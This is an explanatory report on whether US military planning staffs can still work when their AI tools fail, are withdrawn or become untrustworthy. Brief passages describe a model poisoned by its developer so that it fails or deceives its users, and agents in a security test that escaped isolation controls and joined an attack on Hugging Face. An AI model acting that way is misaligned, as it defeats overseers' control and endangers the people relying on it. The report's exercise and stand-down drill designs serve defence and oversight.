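# Testing whether military staffs can still plan without AI

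## How military staffs plan, and what AI now does for them

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, work out options and write orders for a commander. US staffs now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read incoming orders, draft plans and, in some headquarters, propose options to the commander. A degraded-mode exercise tests whether a staff can still produce sound options in time when some or all of its usual planning and data tools are missing or unreliable. Few researchers have tested staffs this way, and much of the relevant evidence comes from pilots, doctors, students and navigators.

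### Commander and staff

One person cannot take in everything that bears on a battle: changing intelligence, the condition of friendly units, the terrain, fuel and ammunition, and new instructions from above. Armies therefore divide the information among the sections of a staff, and each section gives the commander its judgement, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. A supply officer, for example, tracks the litres of fuel in the trucks and works out how long the brigade can fight on them, which is what the commander needs to know. The same article reports that the Army has found commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because their staffs present raw data without analysis.

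Under US Army doctrine, the commander defines the problem and the result the operation should achieve, chooses which part of the operation will be decisive, and accepts the risk. The staff maintains the running estimates, compares options and turns the commander's guidance into orders that units can carry out. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe this division of labour in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They served on a brigade staff that planned with AI tools in 2026 and tried to use the tools only for the staff's tasks.

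### The seven steps, at a river line

Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning a higher headquarters' order into their own. Suppose a division expects the enemy to reach a river line in 72 hours and orders one of its brigades, a formation of a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, to defend that line.

The process begins with receipt of mission. The operations section alerts the rest of the staff, the officers collect maps and the division's order, and the commander gives some initial guidance. According to *Military Decision Making Process Brief*, a set of training notes based on an older field manual, the staff also divides up the available time at this point and sends subordinate units a warning order, which is a preliminary notice of what is coming. At the river it could be a few lines long: the battalions will defend the west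 bank, the engineers should start moving mines and wire, and the full order will follow tomorrow morning.

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters keeps one third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to its subordinates. If a brigade has 72 hours, it must issue its order within 24. Each battalion then has 48 hours, of which it keeps 16 and leaves 32 to its companies. Subordinates get the larger share because soldiers at the bottom of the chain have to dig the positions, lay the mines and rehearse the counter-attack. Even a perfect brigade order leaves them only half a day for all of this if it arrives at hour 60. Warning orders give the battalions more time by letting them start planning while the brigade is still at work.

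In the second step, mission analysis, the staff reads the division's order to identify the brigade's tasks. The order states some of them explicitly, such as holding two bridges until a friendly reconnaissance unit has withdrawn across them. The staff must infer others, such as guiding that unit through the brigade's own minefields and preparing the bridges for demolition afterwards. The staff also lists the brigade's limits and its own assumptions, for example that the river will stay too high for tanks to ford.

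The next step is course of action development. A course of action is one complete way of carrying out the mission. The brigade could place most of its strength on the bank and fight the enemy at the water. It could also leave a thin screen there, let part of the enemy force cross, and attack that part with a strong reserve while the river separates it from the rest. The option set is all the courses of action that the staff presents to the commander for one decision.

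In the fourth step, the staff tests each course of action in a war game, with some officers playing the enemy and others responding move by move. They may work along one enemy approach route or concentrate on a single critical place, such as a crossing site. At the river, the war game might show that the reserve needs 40 minutes to reach the northern bridge, while the enemy needs only 30 to get a tank company over it. In the fifth step, the officers compare the remaining courses of action, often in a decision matrix, a table that scores each one against the same criteria. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the Army's reference guide for staffs, includes an example. In the sixth step, the commander approves a course of action. In the last, the staff writes and distributes the operations order, the full five-paragraph order that gives every unit its task, boundaries, timings and support.

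Real staffs often do less than this. The foreword to an Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that units' ability to plan in detail had declined significantly over the preceding decade and that units short of time often leave steps out. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduces a later handbook as an attempt to reverse negative trends that trainers were still seeing. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on division headquarters in large-scale combat, describes planners who go straight from developing a course of action to choosing targets, without a war game. These complaints began before generative AI was common in headquarters. A staff that plans badly with its AI switched off may therefore have planned badly before it had any, and an examiner cannot tell from the failure alone whether using AI caused it.

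### A brigade at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, one of the Army's combat training centres, where brigades fight a simulated battle against a resident opposing force. The brigade had prepared for a year. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that his staff had trained large language models (the systems behind chatbots) on joint, Army and division doctrine and given each staff section its own bots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*.

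The three captains' Modern War Institute article describes how a brigade staff used AI tools during planning. At receipt of mission, the officers fed the division's order into a tool that pulled out tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. For mission analysis, a separate tool gave the operations officer a structured draft to correct, where he would otherwise have had a folder of marked-up notes. The captains put the most emphasis on the twelfth hour of planning, when the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, with the intelligence and fire support officers adding detail. Thirty minutes later, the software had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's operations order in the correct format. The staff also used software to draft timelines and the matrices that show which unit does what and when. These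 documents have to change whenever the plan does, and the captains say the software took over most of that work. The brigade's executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery support if the main attack breaks through half an hour early, and took them to a staff meeting.

The staff produced three complete operations orders in this way, each in roughly 23 hours. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a staff that takes 23 hours to plan must start at least 69 hours before the operation, so the pace would just have suited the river line. The captains say that the brigade published a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order, while Bell said that it "can" send one out in under half an hour. Both may be right, since Bell was describing what the staff is able to do rather than what it did. Bell also said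 that battalions, which in a defence typically get their orders at about the time the enemy's scouts appear, had theirs done 72 hours ahead. They put in every planned obstacle, rehearsed, added more obstacles, and held against three chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the AI. The captains write that their pace significantly exceeds that of most brigade staffs at a training centre, but they give no figures for those staffs, and the brigade did not plan a comparable operation without the tools. The brigade had also spent a year changing how it planned, which could account for part of the gain. Kuczynski notes that staffs that practise the planning process before a training-centre rotation consistently do better during it, with or without AI.

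The tools also made mistakes, including wrong unit designations, phase lines (the lines on a map by which units coordinate their movement) in the wrong sequence, and plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some calculated movement times were off by thirty to sixty minutes, which at the river would use up the reserve's whole margin for arriving in time. The captains write that the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the software's output as validated. The captains do not say how many errors there were, and the number missed is unknown. The checking depended on officers who knew the plan well enough to notice a false name in an otherwise clean paragraph.

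The brigade kept AI out of course of action development. The plans officer, Bell and the operations officer worked out the concepts at the map, without software. The captains and their commander again differ, this time over the reason. The captains regard deciding where to mass forces and what risk to run as part of command, which no machine should take over however good it becomes. Bell's objection, in the Breaking Defense report, was that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." He was willing to have AI test courses of action that people had devised. A better model would answer only Bell's objection, so the brigade may not keep AI out of this step permanently.

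Despite that restraint, the brigade did not produce a human-only option set, which is one that a staff makes with no AI tool in use during the planning. The officers at Fort Polk drew up their courses of action from a mission analysis that software had helped to draft. If the tool had overlooked an implied task and no one had noticed, every option would have had the same gap.

Student officers at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College showed a similar pattern using the joint planning process, a related method. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on four exercises in which a few students had access to a large language model. According to surveys and usage data, they used it mostly in mission analysis and less in the later steps. They also used it more when assigned a job outside their own specialty. An artilleryman playing a supply planner was eager to consult the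 model, while students working in their own field often found its answers redundant. If working staffs behave the same way, the officers who use AI most will be the ones least able to check its answers or plan without it.

### Systems that propose options

Other parts of the US military want AI to do what Bell's brigade would not let it do. In June 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds"; they do not select or strike targets on their own. Officials said the agents would also recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD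 Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. It is unclear whether these options are courses of action in the sense used at the river, because a proposal to strike a newly found radar, for example, is much smaller than a plan for a brigade's defence.

The status of Agent Network is also uncertain. The June announcement promised testing throughout development and fielding but gave no results and no date by which commands would be using the system regularly. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme described great enthusiasm for agents across the department but acknowledged that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. Thunderforge, a planning project involving the company Scale AI, has similar aims. In *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*,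 a post on the company's site, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe, mostly in the future tense, agents that will run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action.

The platforms beneath these projects are already widely used. Agent Network builds on the software behind the Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence and other data for commanders. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that offers commercial chatbots to the whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A senior official has since claimed that the site had more than two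 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These totals include people who only want to tidy an email, and they don't show how many staffs plan with the tools.

An example from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, is closer to staff work. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command seated software specialists beside its operations staff during the Iran war. One tool they built summarises the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of people's time. Producing that summary is much of the labour behind a running estimate. The figures come from the command's chief data and AI officer, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*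 found no independent confirmation of them.

Oversight has grown more slowly. The Pentagon office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a government audit described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Some writers want to go further and shrink the staffs themselves. The War on the Rocks article describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software beat human planners on speed and on the viability of its plans. It argues for smaller headquarters that are harder for an enemy to find, with the largest cuts among staff who produce information and the smallest among those with the experience to challenge it. It also warns that officers who stop practising unaided planning may be unable to do it when the network is down or the data is corrupt.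 A smaller staff would then have fewer people to fall back on.

The captains from Fort Polk came to share this worry through experience. Their tools had run on a connected, unclassified network in benign conditions, none of which a staff in combat could count on. Even in peacetime a supplier can fall out of favour, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. In the Modern War Institute article, the captains advise staffs to assume that connections will fail, establish which tools still work when they do, and rehearse planning without them. "A staff that cannot plan without its tools has not adopted AI," they write; it has become dependent. They describe no such rehearsal in their own rotation, and they do not say how a commander would judge the result of one. Passing a single exercise with the tools switched off could show that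 a staff can plan without them whenever it needs to, or only that it had rehearsed for that exercise, and a commander would need a way to tell which.

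## The ways a staff can lose its AI, and whether to train for them

Before a commander can judge an exercise with the AI tools switched off, someone has to decide what kind of loss it represents. Degraded mode covers both a brigade whose satellite link has gone down and one whose software has started to give subtly false answers. Officers notice a dead link at once, but they may never find out that their software is faulty. Exercise planners imitate such losses through denial, the deliberate removal of a tool, data source or network, and what they remove has to match the loss they have in mind.

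### The network fails

The tools at Fort Polk ran over a connected network, and GenAI.mil is a website, so jamming or a cut cable can cut off access to such tools even though the software still works. The officers still have their laptops, any files they saved, printed orders, paper maps and probably voice radio. They notice within minutes because pages stop loading. Jamming may also block GPS.

To imitate a lost connection, an exercise has to cut the connection itself. If the organizers block only the chatbot, the officers keep shared maps, live unit positions and messaging, and their commander may overestimate how well they would plan without those tools. It also matters whether the officers know how long the outage will last. If they know the link will be back at noon, they can wait for it, but in a real outage they would have to decide how long to wait before starting again by hand. The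 link also has to be down from the beginning for the staff to produce a human-only option set.

### The data go stale or false

Software can also work as designed but on bad information. At the river line, the staff assumed that the water would stay too high for tanks to ford. If the gauge reading behind that assumption is three days old and the river has since dropped, every course of action that relies on that assumption is unsound. An enemy can also deceive a headquarters deliberately, using decoy formations and spoofed signals, without touching its software, as War on the Rocks points out, and a headquarters that has cut too many of its human analysts may only process the false picture more efficiently.

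The officers in this situation still have all their tools. Switching off the AI does not help by itself, because officers working by hand from the same gauge reading would make the same mistake. They need a second source, such as a scout who can look at the river. They can spot an old reading by checking its time stamp, but a forged reading has a fresh time stamp, so they can detect it only by comparing it with another source.

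An exercise should therefore leave the tools running, feed old or false data through the ordinary channels, and keep at least one accurate source within the staff's reach. Without that source, whether the officers found the error would depend mostly on luck.

### The supplier or the government withdraws the model

A staff can lose a model for legal or commercial reasons while its network and data are intact. The officers keep the rest of their software, perhaps including a competitor's model. They usually learn of the loss from a memo and have some time to prepare. The US military went through a withdrawal of this kind in 2026.

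On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products over six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

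In a 6 March memo, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then gave senior commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported. Commanders were to give priority to removing them from nuclear weapons and missile defence systems. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", and applicants had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) included a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests".

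Claude was mainly used to go through large amounts of intelligence reporting, summarise it and pick out patterns, a source told CBS News. Some users lost that help quickly. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times quoted an official who said that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Other staff were "slow-rolling" the change, a Pentagon technologist said, because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. For operations in the war itself, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

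Meanwhile, the deadline moved from 27 August, when Hegseth's six months would have ended, to 2 September in Davies's March memo. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) calculated from the documents. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, only on 21 May. Contractors first had to find out where they used Claude, since a program can depend on it through another company's software without its users knowing.

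That same month US forces took part in African Lion, a multinational exercise in Morocco. Officers there used the Maven Smart System, whose interface still relied on Claude, according to several military and industry sources cited in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026).

Accounts conflict on how the phase-out ended. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had been in use until the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline,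 *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, although they gave no date for Claude's removal from Maven.

The courts could still reverse the ban. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August over one set of restrictions, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the supply-chain designation two to one on 25 September (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael said on television that the department was not using Claude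 for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (reposted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His claim is narrower than October's blanket statement, and some offices may still use Claude for other work.

Most users therefore had more than seven months to find a substitute. The published accounts also concern analysts and software developers, not planning staffs. An official who searches a dataset in Excel loses time, but that is little evidence of whether a brigade staff could plan the defence of a river without AI.

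To imitate a withdrawal, an exercise should remove one supplier's model and everything that staff and contractors have built on it, such as saved prompts, workflows and agents, but leave a rival model in place if the staff would have one in a real withdrawal. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the company that makes Maven, says that swapping one model for another is simple. Operators are slower to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worries in the same article that early in a switch they will keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Giving a staff an unfamiliar model for a day would show whether that happens.

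### The tool runs, but the staff can no longer trust it

A model that someone has tampered with would keep giving clear, well-formatted answers, with no outage signal to alert the staff. So would a misaligned model, which is one that pursues something other than what its users want. The officers would still have their network, their data and the tool itself, along with a stack of drafts the tool had already worked on. They would go into degraded mode only if someone noticed a problem and someone then decided to stop using the tool.

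Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that Michael described this danger on a podcast in March, saying a "rogue developer" could poison a model so that it failed when the military needed it or tricked its users. The D.C. Circuit later accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, because the company had trained it and could in theory push updates to it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Michael's remark and this part of the ruling concern what a developer could do, not a proven act of sabotage. A staff can also have good reason to distrust a tool that nobody has tampered with. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude for compiling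 lists of targets.

As at Fort Polk, the person most likely to notice is an officer who knows the subject well, but ordinary errors like the ones there make deliberate ones harder to recognize. Suppose a poisoned model understated the reserve's march time to the northern bridge by twenty minutes. The section chief who caught the mistake would probably correct the figure, as he had corrected others, and carry on, with no reason to think that it was deliberate or that there were more like it. A warning might instead come from a security office or the supplier, and the staff would then have to act on a report it could not check.

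Asking a model the same question twice is a rough test of it. One contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Inconsistent answers at least give users a reason to be careful, but a poisoned model could be consistent. Putting the question to another company's model is a better test, as long as the two models do not draw on the same false data.

An officer with good reason to suspect the tool may still find it hard to act. Stopping its use slows the staff immediately, while the benefit is uncertain, and the doubter may be a captain whose colonel wants the order out by hour 24. The staff also has to work out what to discard, because it is still relying on the tool if it closes the program but keeps the drafts. If the doubt arises in hour 14, the mission analysis, the warning order and the timelines may all contain the tool's work.

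An exercise that opens by announcing that the AI is compromised tests only what a staff does after the decision to stop using it. To test what comes before that decision too, the controllers have to leave the tool running and secretly alter some of its output. They then record whether anyone notices, who decides to stop, how long the decision takes and which documents the staff throws away. In some runs they should alter nothing. Otherwise a staff could do well by distrusting the software every time, and in a real operation that habit would make it give up a working tool.

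### Everything digital goes

When computers, phones and satellite navigation all fail at once, everyone notices, and the officers have only paper, whiteboards, speech and memory to work with. To simulate this, an exercise has to remove every screen and phone, including personal devices.

The Missouri Air National Guard's 139th Operations Group, which flies C-130 transport aircraft, came close to this in May 2025, in a four-day exercise called Operations Goes Dark. According to Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack*, a simulated enemy attack cut the internet for hours at a time on the first two days and altogether on the last two. The airmen also had to work without phones and GPS. They drew up missions on whiteboards instead of slides. Runners carried sticky notes with take-off details half a mile across the base, and others watched the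 aircraft leave and reported back to the operations staff in person. Pilots navigated by clock, paper chart and landmarks, and troops on the ground used smoke to warn them that a drop zone was unsafe.

The aircraft flew, but Captain Kyle Hutchison, a pilot who planned the exercise, said that working without phones added a lot of time because people normally use them to settle many simple things. A detail such as a take-off time could also change as it passed from person to person, and the error could then upset other plans. Everyone had learned to navigate by chart during training but had not done it for years, and Hutchison called this part of the exercise "kind of a shocking revelation". He concluded that the unit needed an established, routinely updated paper process for checking crews and authorising flights.

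The denial was incomplete. Air traffic controllers still had to watch for civilian aircraft near the base, which Hutchison called "non-negotiable". The rest of the base was not taking part, and support staff tried satellite phones to get weather reports from stations outside the imagined jamming area. The unit's own officers planned the exercise and described how it went, without giving times or error counts. The unit's work was also airlift. Getting a loaded aircraft off the ground takes a good deal of coordination, but most of it follows a known procedure, and nobody at the base had to devise competing courses of action for a commander. A brigade staff could copy the method, but the Missouri exercise gives little idea of how good that staff's plan would be.

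### The case for training without AI

Training for one of these losses is worth the time only if the loss is likely enough and would come when the staff needs a plan. People working without AI must also be able to make a plan good enough to use, and there must be no cheaper backup.

The phase-out of Claude shows that a staff can lose its AI. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be working on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it was removed after a contract dispute. A supplier is now less likely to switch off a model overnight, because NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, bars companies from disabling or degrading deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. But the rule can't prevent enemy jamming, and it would not have kept Claude in use, since the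 government itself ordered the removal. How likely a staff is to lose its networks and data in a future war is a matter of judgement. War on the Rocks advises any force preparing to fight a peer adversary to assume that its data will get worse.

Timing strengthens the case for training for network loss and weakens it for withdrawal. An enemy has most reason to jam a headquarters when the battle starts, which is also when the staff has the most planning to do, and the staff can't put off the jamming. A government can postpone its own ban. The order against Claude came one day before a war, but the military still used Claude in that war because it had allowed itself six months to stop.

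It is less certain that a human-only plan would be good enough. In the Nellis trial, software took less than a minute to build courses of action, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions were rated viable. These figures suggest that unaided planning is a poor fallback, but War on the Rocks notes that the trial was a two-week sprint and that the vendor had cleaned and arranged the data beforehand. The brigade at the river also has 24 hours to plan, and the Nellis figures don't show what people could do with that much time. If the brigade has lost its tools, its only alternative to a human-only plan is a late plan or none. Still, if planning skill fades when AI does the work, staffs that have used it for years may do worse than the planners at Nellis.

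Whether to train for losing AI also depends on the kind of decision. At the African Lion exercise, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that his team had made one targeting decision in three minutes and that it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The older method can't serve as a backup if the target drives away after twenty minutes, but a staff planning a defence that begins in three days has time for a few extra hours of work.

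### The AI-first reply

Pentagon policy emphasizes a different solution, which is more and better AI. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised to reward "AI-first re-conceptions of legacy approaches". AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that Hegseth wants the services to redesign their workflows as if today's AI had existed when they first drew them up, and that he calls these expectations "AI fitness standards". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the department must also adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute. They note that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects.

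Some officials already work in this spirit. One told Vincent that team members may not bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". A headquarters that redesigned all its planning this way might soon have no manual method to fall back on. Training without AI would then require staff to maintain a second, older way of working alongside the one they use every day, which would be a real burden.

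There are good arguments for preventing the loss of AI instead of training for it. A model that runs on the headquarters' own computers would keep working if the link were cut. If it were an open model whose files the military held, it would also keep working if its maker withdrew. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same memorandum calls for the rapid adoption of models from several vendors. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, and that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. On 1 May the department raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

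General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, told CBS News of AI that it would be "foolish not to adopt it because our adversaries will." A staff that needs a day for what its opponent does in an hour may lose however well it plans. Training days are also scarce, and a brigade that spends four of them planning on whiteboards has four fewer for learning to use and check the software it will have most of the time.

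Local models are a good solution when the link is cut, as long as the computers have power and someone can load fresh data by another route. For short outages, they may well be a cheaper backup than regular training without AI. But they don't protect against false data, or against poisoning if the model was already poisoned when it was copied.

Having eight suppliers gives only limited protection against withdrawal. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also forbid the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so a second supplier could fall out with the department over the same questions. Replacing an existing system can mean 12 to 18 months of certification, the head of one security contractor told Reuters in a report carried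 by Air Force Times, although Michael's figures suggest that the move off Claude went faster. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to keep up with the added suppliers. They expect operators to bypass systems whose failure modes nobody has mapped. A network failure could also cut off all eight suppliers' models at once, or they could all read the same spoofed data.

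The argument from speed holds for decisions that must be made within minutes, and training people to make those unaided would probably waste their time. For slower decisions, it is a reason to use AI whenever it works, which advocates of unaided training generally accept, but it doesn't apply to the hours when the AI is down. The enemy may have lost tools too. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents present AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. A staff that could still plan by hand might therefore have the advantage once both sides had lost their software.

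The objection that staffs have too few training days is harder to answer. We would need to know how much a staff gains from a day of unaided planning and how much it loses from one less day with its software, and neither figure seems to exist. Exercise planners could at least use less training time by having a staff do a single step by hand, such as mission analysis, during an exercise it was already going to hold, much as the Missouri airmen kept flying during theirs.

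### Surviving an outage, checking the machine and refusing it

People want staffs to practise without AI for different purposes, and no single exercise serves them all. A commander who worries about outages, for example, can take the tools away and check whether usable orders reach the battalions in time.

A commander who worries about errors in the AI's drafts needs officers who can tell a good draft from a bad one. Turning the software off would leave them no drafts to check, so the controllers should leave it on, plant mistakes in its drafts, such as a missing implied task or a wrong movement time, and count how many the officers find. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander for Transformation, told Defense One that people need "to be able to critique what we see from AI" so that they are not fooled by a false presentation.

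Planning by hand may help to build that ability, since an officer who has worked out march times knows roughly what they should be, but he may still not use it. Researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, and called this "cognitive surrender". They studied users of such models in general, not military staffs, but an officer who plans well unaided could behave the same way once the software is back on. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its users for such effects.

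To refuse a tool, a staff must be able to manage without it, and someone must have the authority to give it up. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" AI that it did not design and cannot replicate. The phase-out of Claude partly supports his view, because the department called the model an unacceptable risk in March and then used it through a war. But not everyone may have believed in the risk. Davies left that phrase out of her April memo, and Freedom Bunker reported that the California judge found that one designation came from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Some users may have kept Claude because they thought it was safe, and others because they could not do without it.

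To test refusal, controllers would give the staff a plausible but unproven reason to doubt its tool in the middle of planning, with the order due, and watch whether the commander gives it up. They would also need to know whether the staff could finish the order without the tool. If it couldn't, the commander had no real choice, and keeping the tool wouldn't show that the commander had judged the evidence against it to be weak.

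If the tool is a set of agents, the order to stop must also work on the agents themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends testing agents as a team. Tests of one agent at a time can miss what many can do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

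A stand-down drill tests whether AI agents stop when ordered to, while a degraded-mode exercise tests whether the staff can keep planning without them. Being able to stop the agents is of limited use if the staff cannot develop options on its own, because the commander will hesitate to give the order. Even a staff that plans well by hand will have trouble if the agents keep running in the background and changing the data its officers rely on. One exercise could test both. The commander would order the agents to stop, technicians would confirm that they had, and the staff would finish the plan with whatever it had left.

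## Whether planning skill fades when AI does the work

How well a staff can plan when its software stops working depends partly on its officers' own skills. An officer who lets a tool draft every mission analysis gets little practice at drafting one. Most of the evidence on how such reliance affects people comes from outside the military.

### Capacity and one day's performance

A staff's performance on one occasion can differ from its capacity, which is what it could do whenever called upon. Suppose the brigade at the river plans its defence by hand and issues a sound order at hour 22. It may be able to do that in any week of the year, or it may have done well because it had planned for the same river a month earlier or borrowed a gifted plans officer from the division. Likewise, it may issue a poor order only because its best planner is on leave. To judge capacity, a commander has to ask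 how the staff would have done with another mission, on another day, with other people on shift.

Performance with AI switched on is an even weaker guide to what people can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. Those who used the AI scored higher with it than they did afterwards without it. In the last phase they averaged 3.42 correct items a minute, about 11 per cent fewer than the 3.86 averaged by people who had never asked for help. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but participants still chose whether to ask, so part of that gap may only reflect weaker solvers wanting more help. This doesn't affect the drop in scores after the AI was removed, because that compares the same people with and without it.

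In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia warn officers' schools about mistaking short-term performance for learning, citing research on science teaching in which people made that mistake. The three orders at Fort Polk are likewise evidence only of what that brigade's officers could do with its software.

### Skill, teamwork and the means to plan

A staff's capacity to plan without AI depends on individual skill, team practice and material means. An engineer captain has individual skill if he can estimate from a map and a vehicle list how long the reserve will need to reach the northern bridge. With team practice, the staff can get that estimate to the officer who needs it while he can still use it. The staff also needs enough people, paper maps, reference tables for march rates and fuel consumption, and data it can access.

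Suppose half of the river brigade's staff moves to new posts in the summer and equally able officers replace them, so individual skill is unchanged. The previous engineer took every obstacle sketch to the operations desk, but the new one doesn't know that anyone expects this. He plans a minefield across the road that the reserve must use, and nobody notices until the war game. Now suppose that everyone stays, but the network fails and the only current fuel figures are on it. The officers know how to work out how far the reserve can drive and whom to tell, but they can't do the calculation without those figures. Printing the fuel report every evening would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help a staff that has not yet learned to work together.

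Having enough officers can matter as much as having maps. If a mission analysis by hand takes 48 officer-hours and the work can be divided freely, eight officers would finish in six hours. If the headquarters has cut the group to four because software does most of the reading, they would need twelve hours, which is half of the brigade's planning time. The staff may then miss its deadline even though no officer has lost any skill. US Transportation Command could face the same difficulty if the tool that writes its daily summary failed.

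Commanders have reasons to make such cuts. The Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* cites a report that AI drastically reduced the number of people XVIII Airborne Corps needed for targeting, and adds that doctrine does not yet reflect this reduction. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) describes headquarters that have grown to cope with air, space and information warfare, with diminishing returns. Every section must keep its picture consistent with every other section's, and going from six sections to twelve raises the number of pairs that could disagree from 15 to 66.

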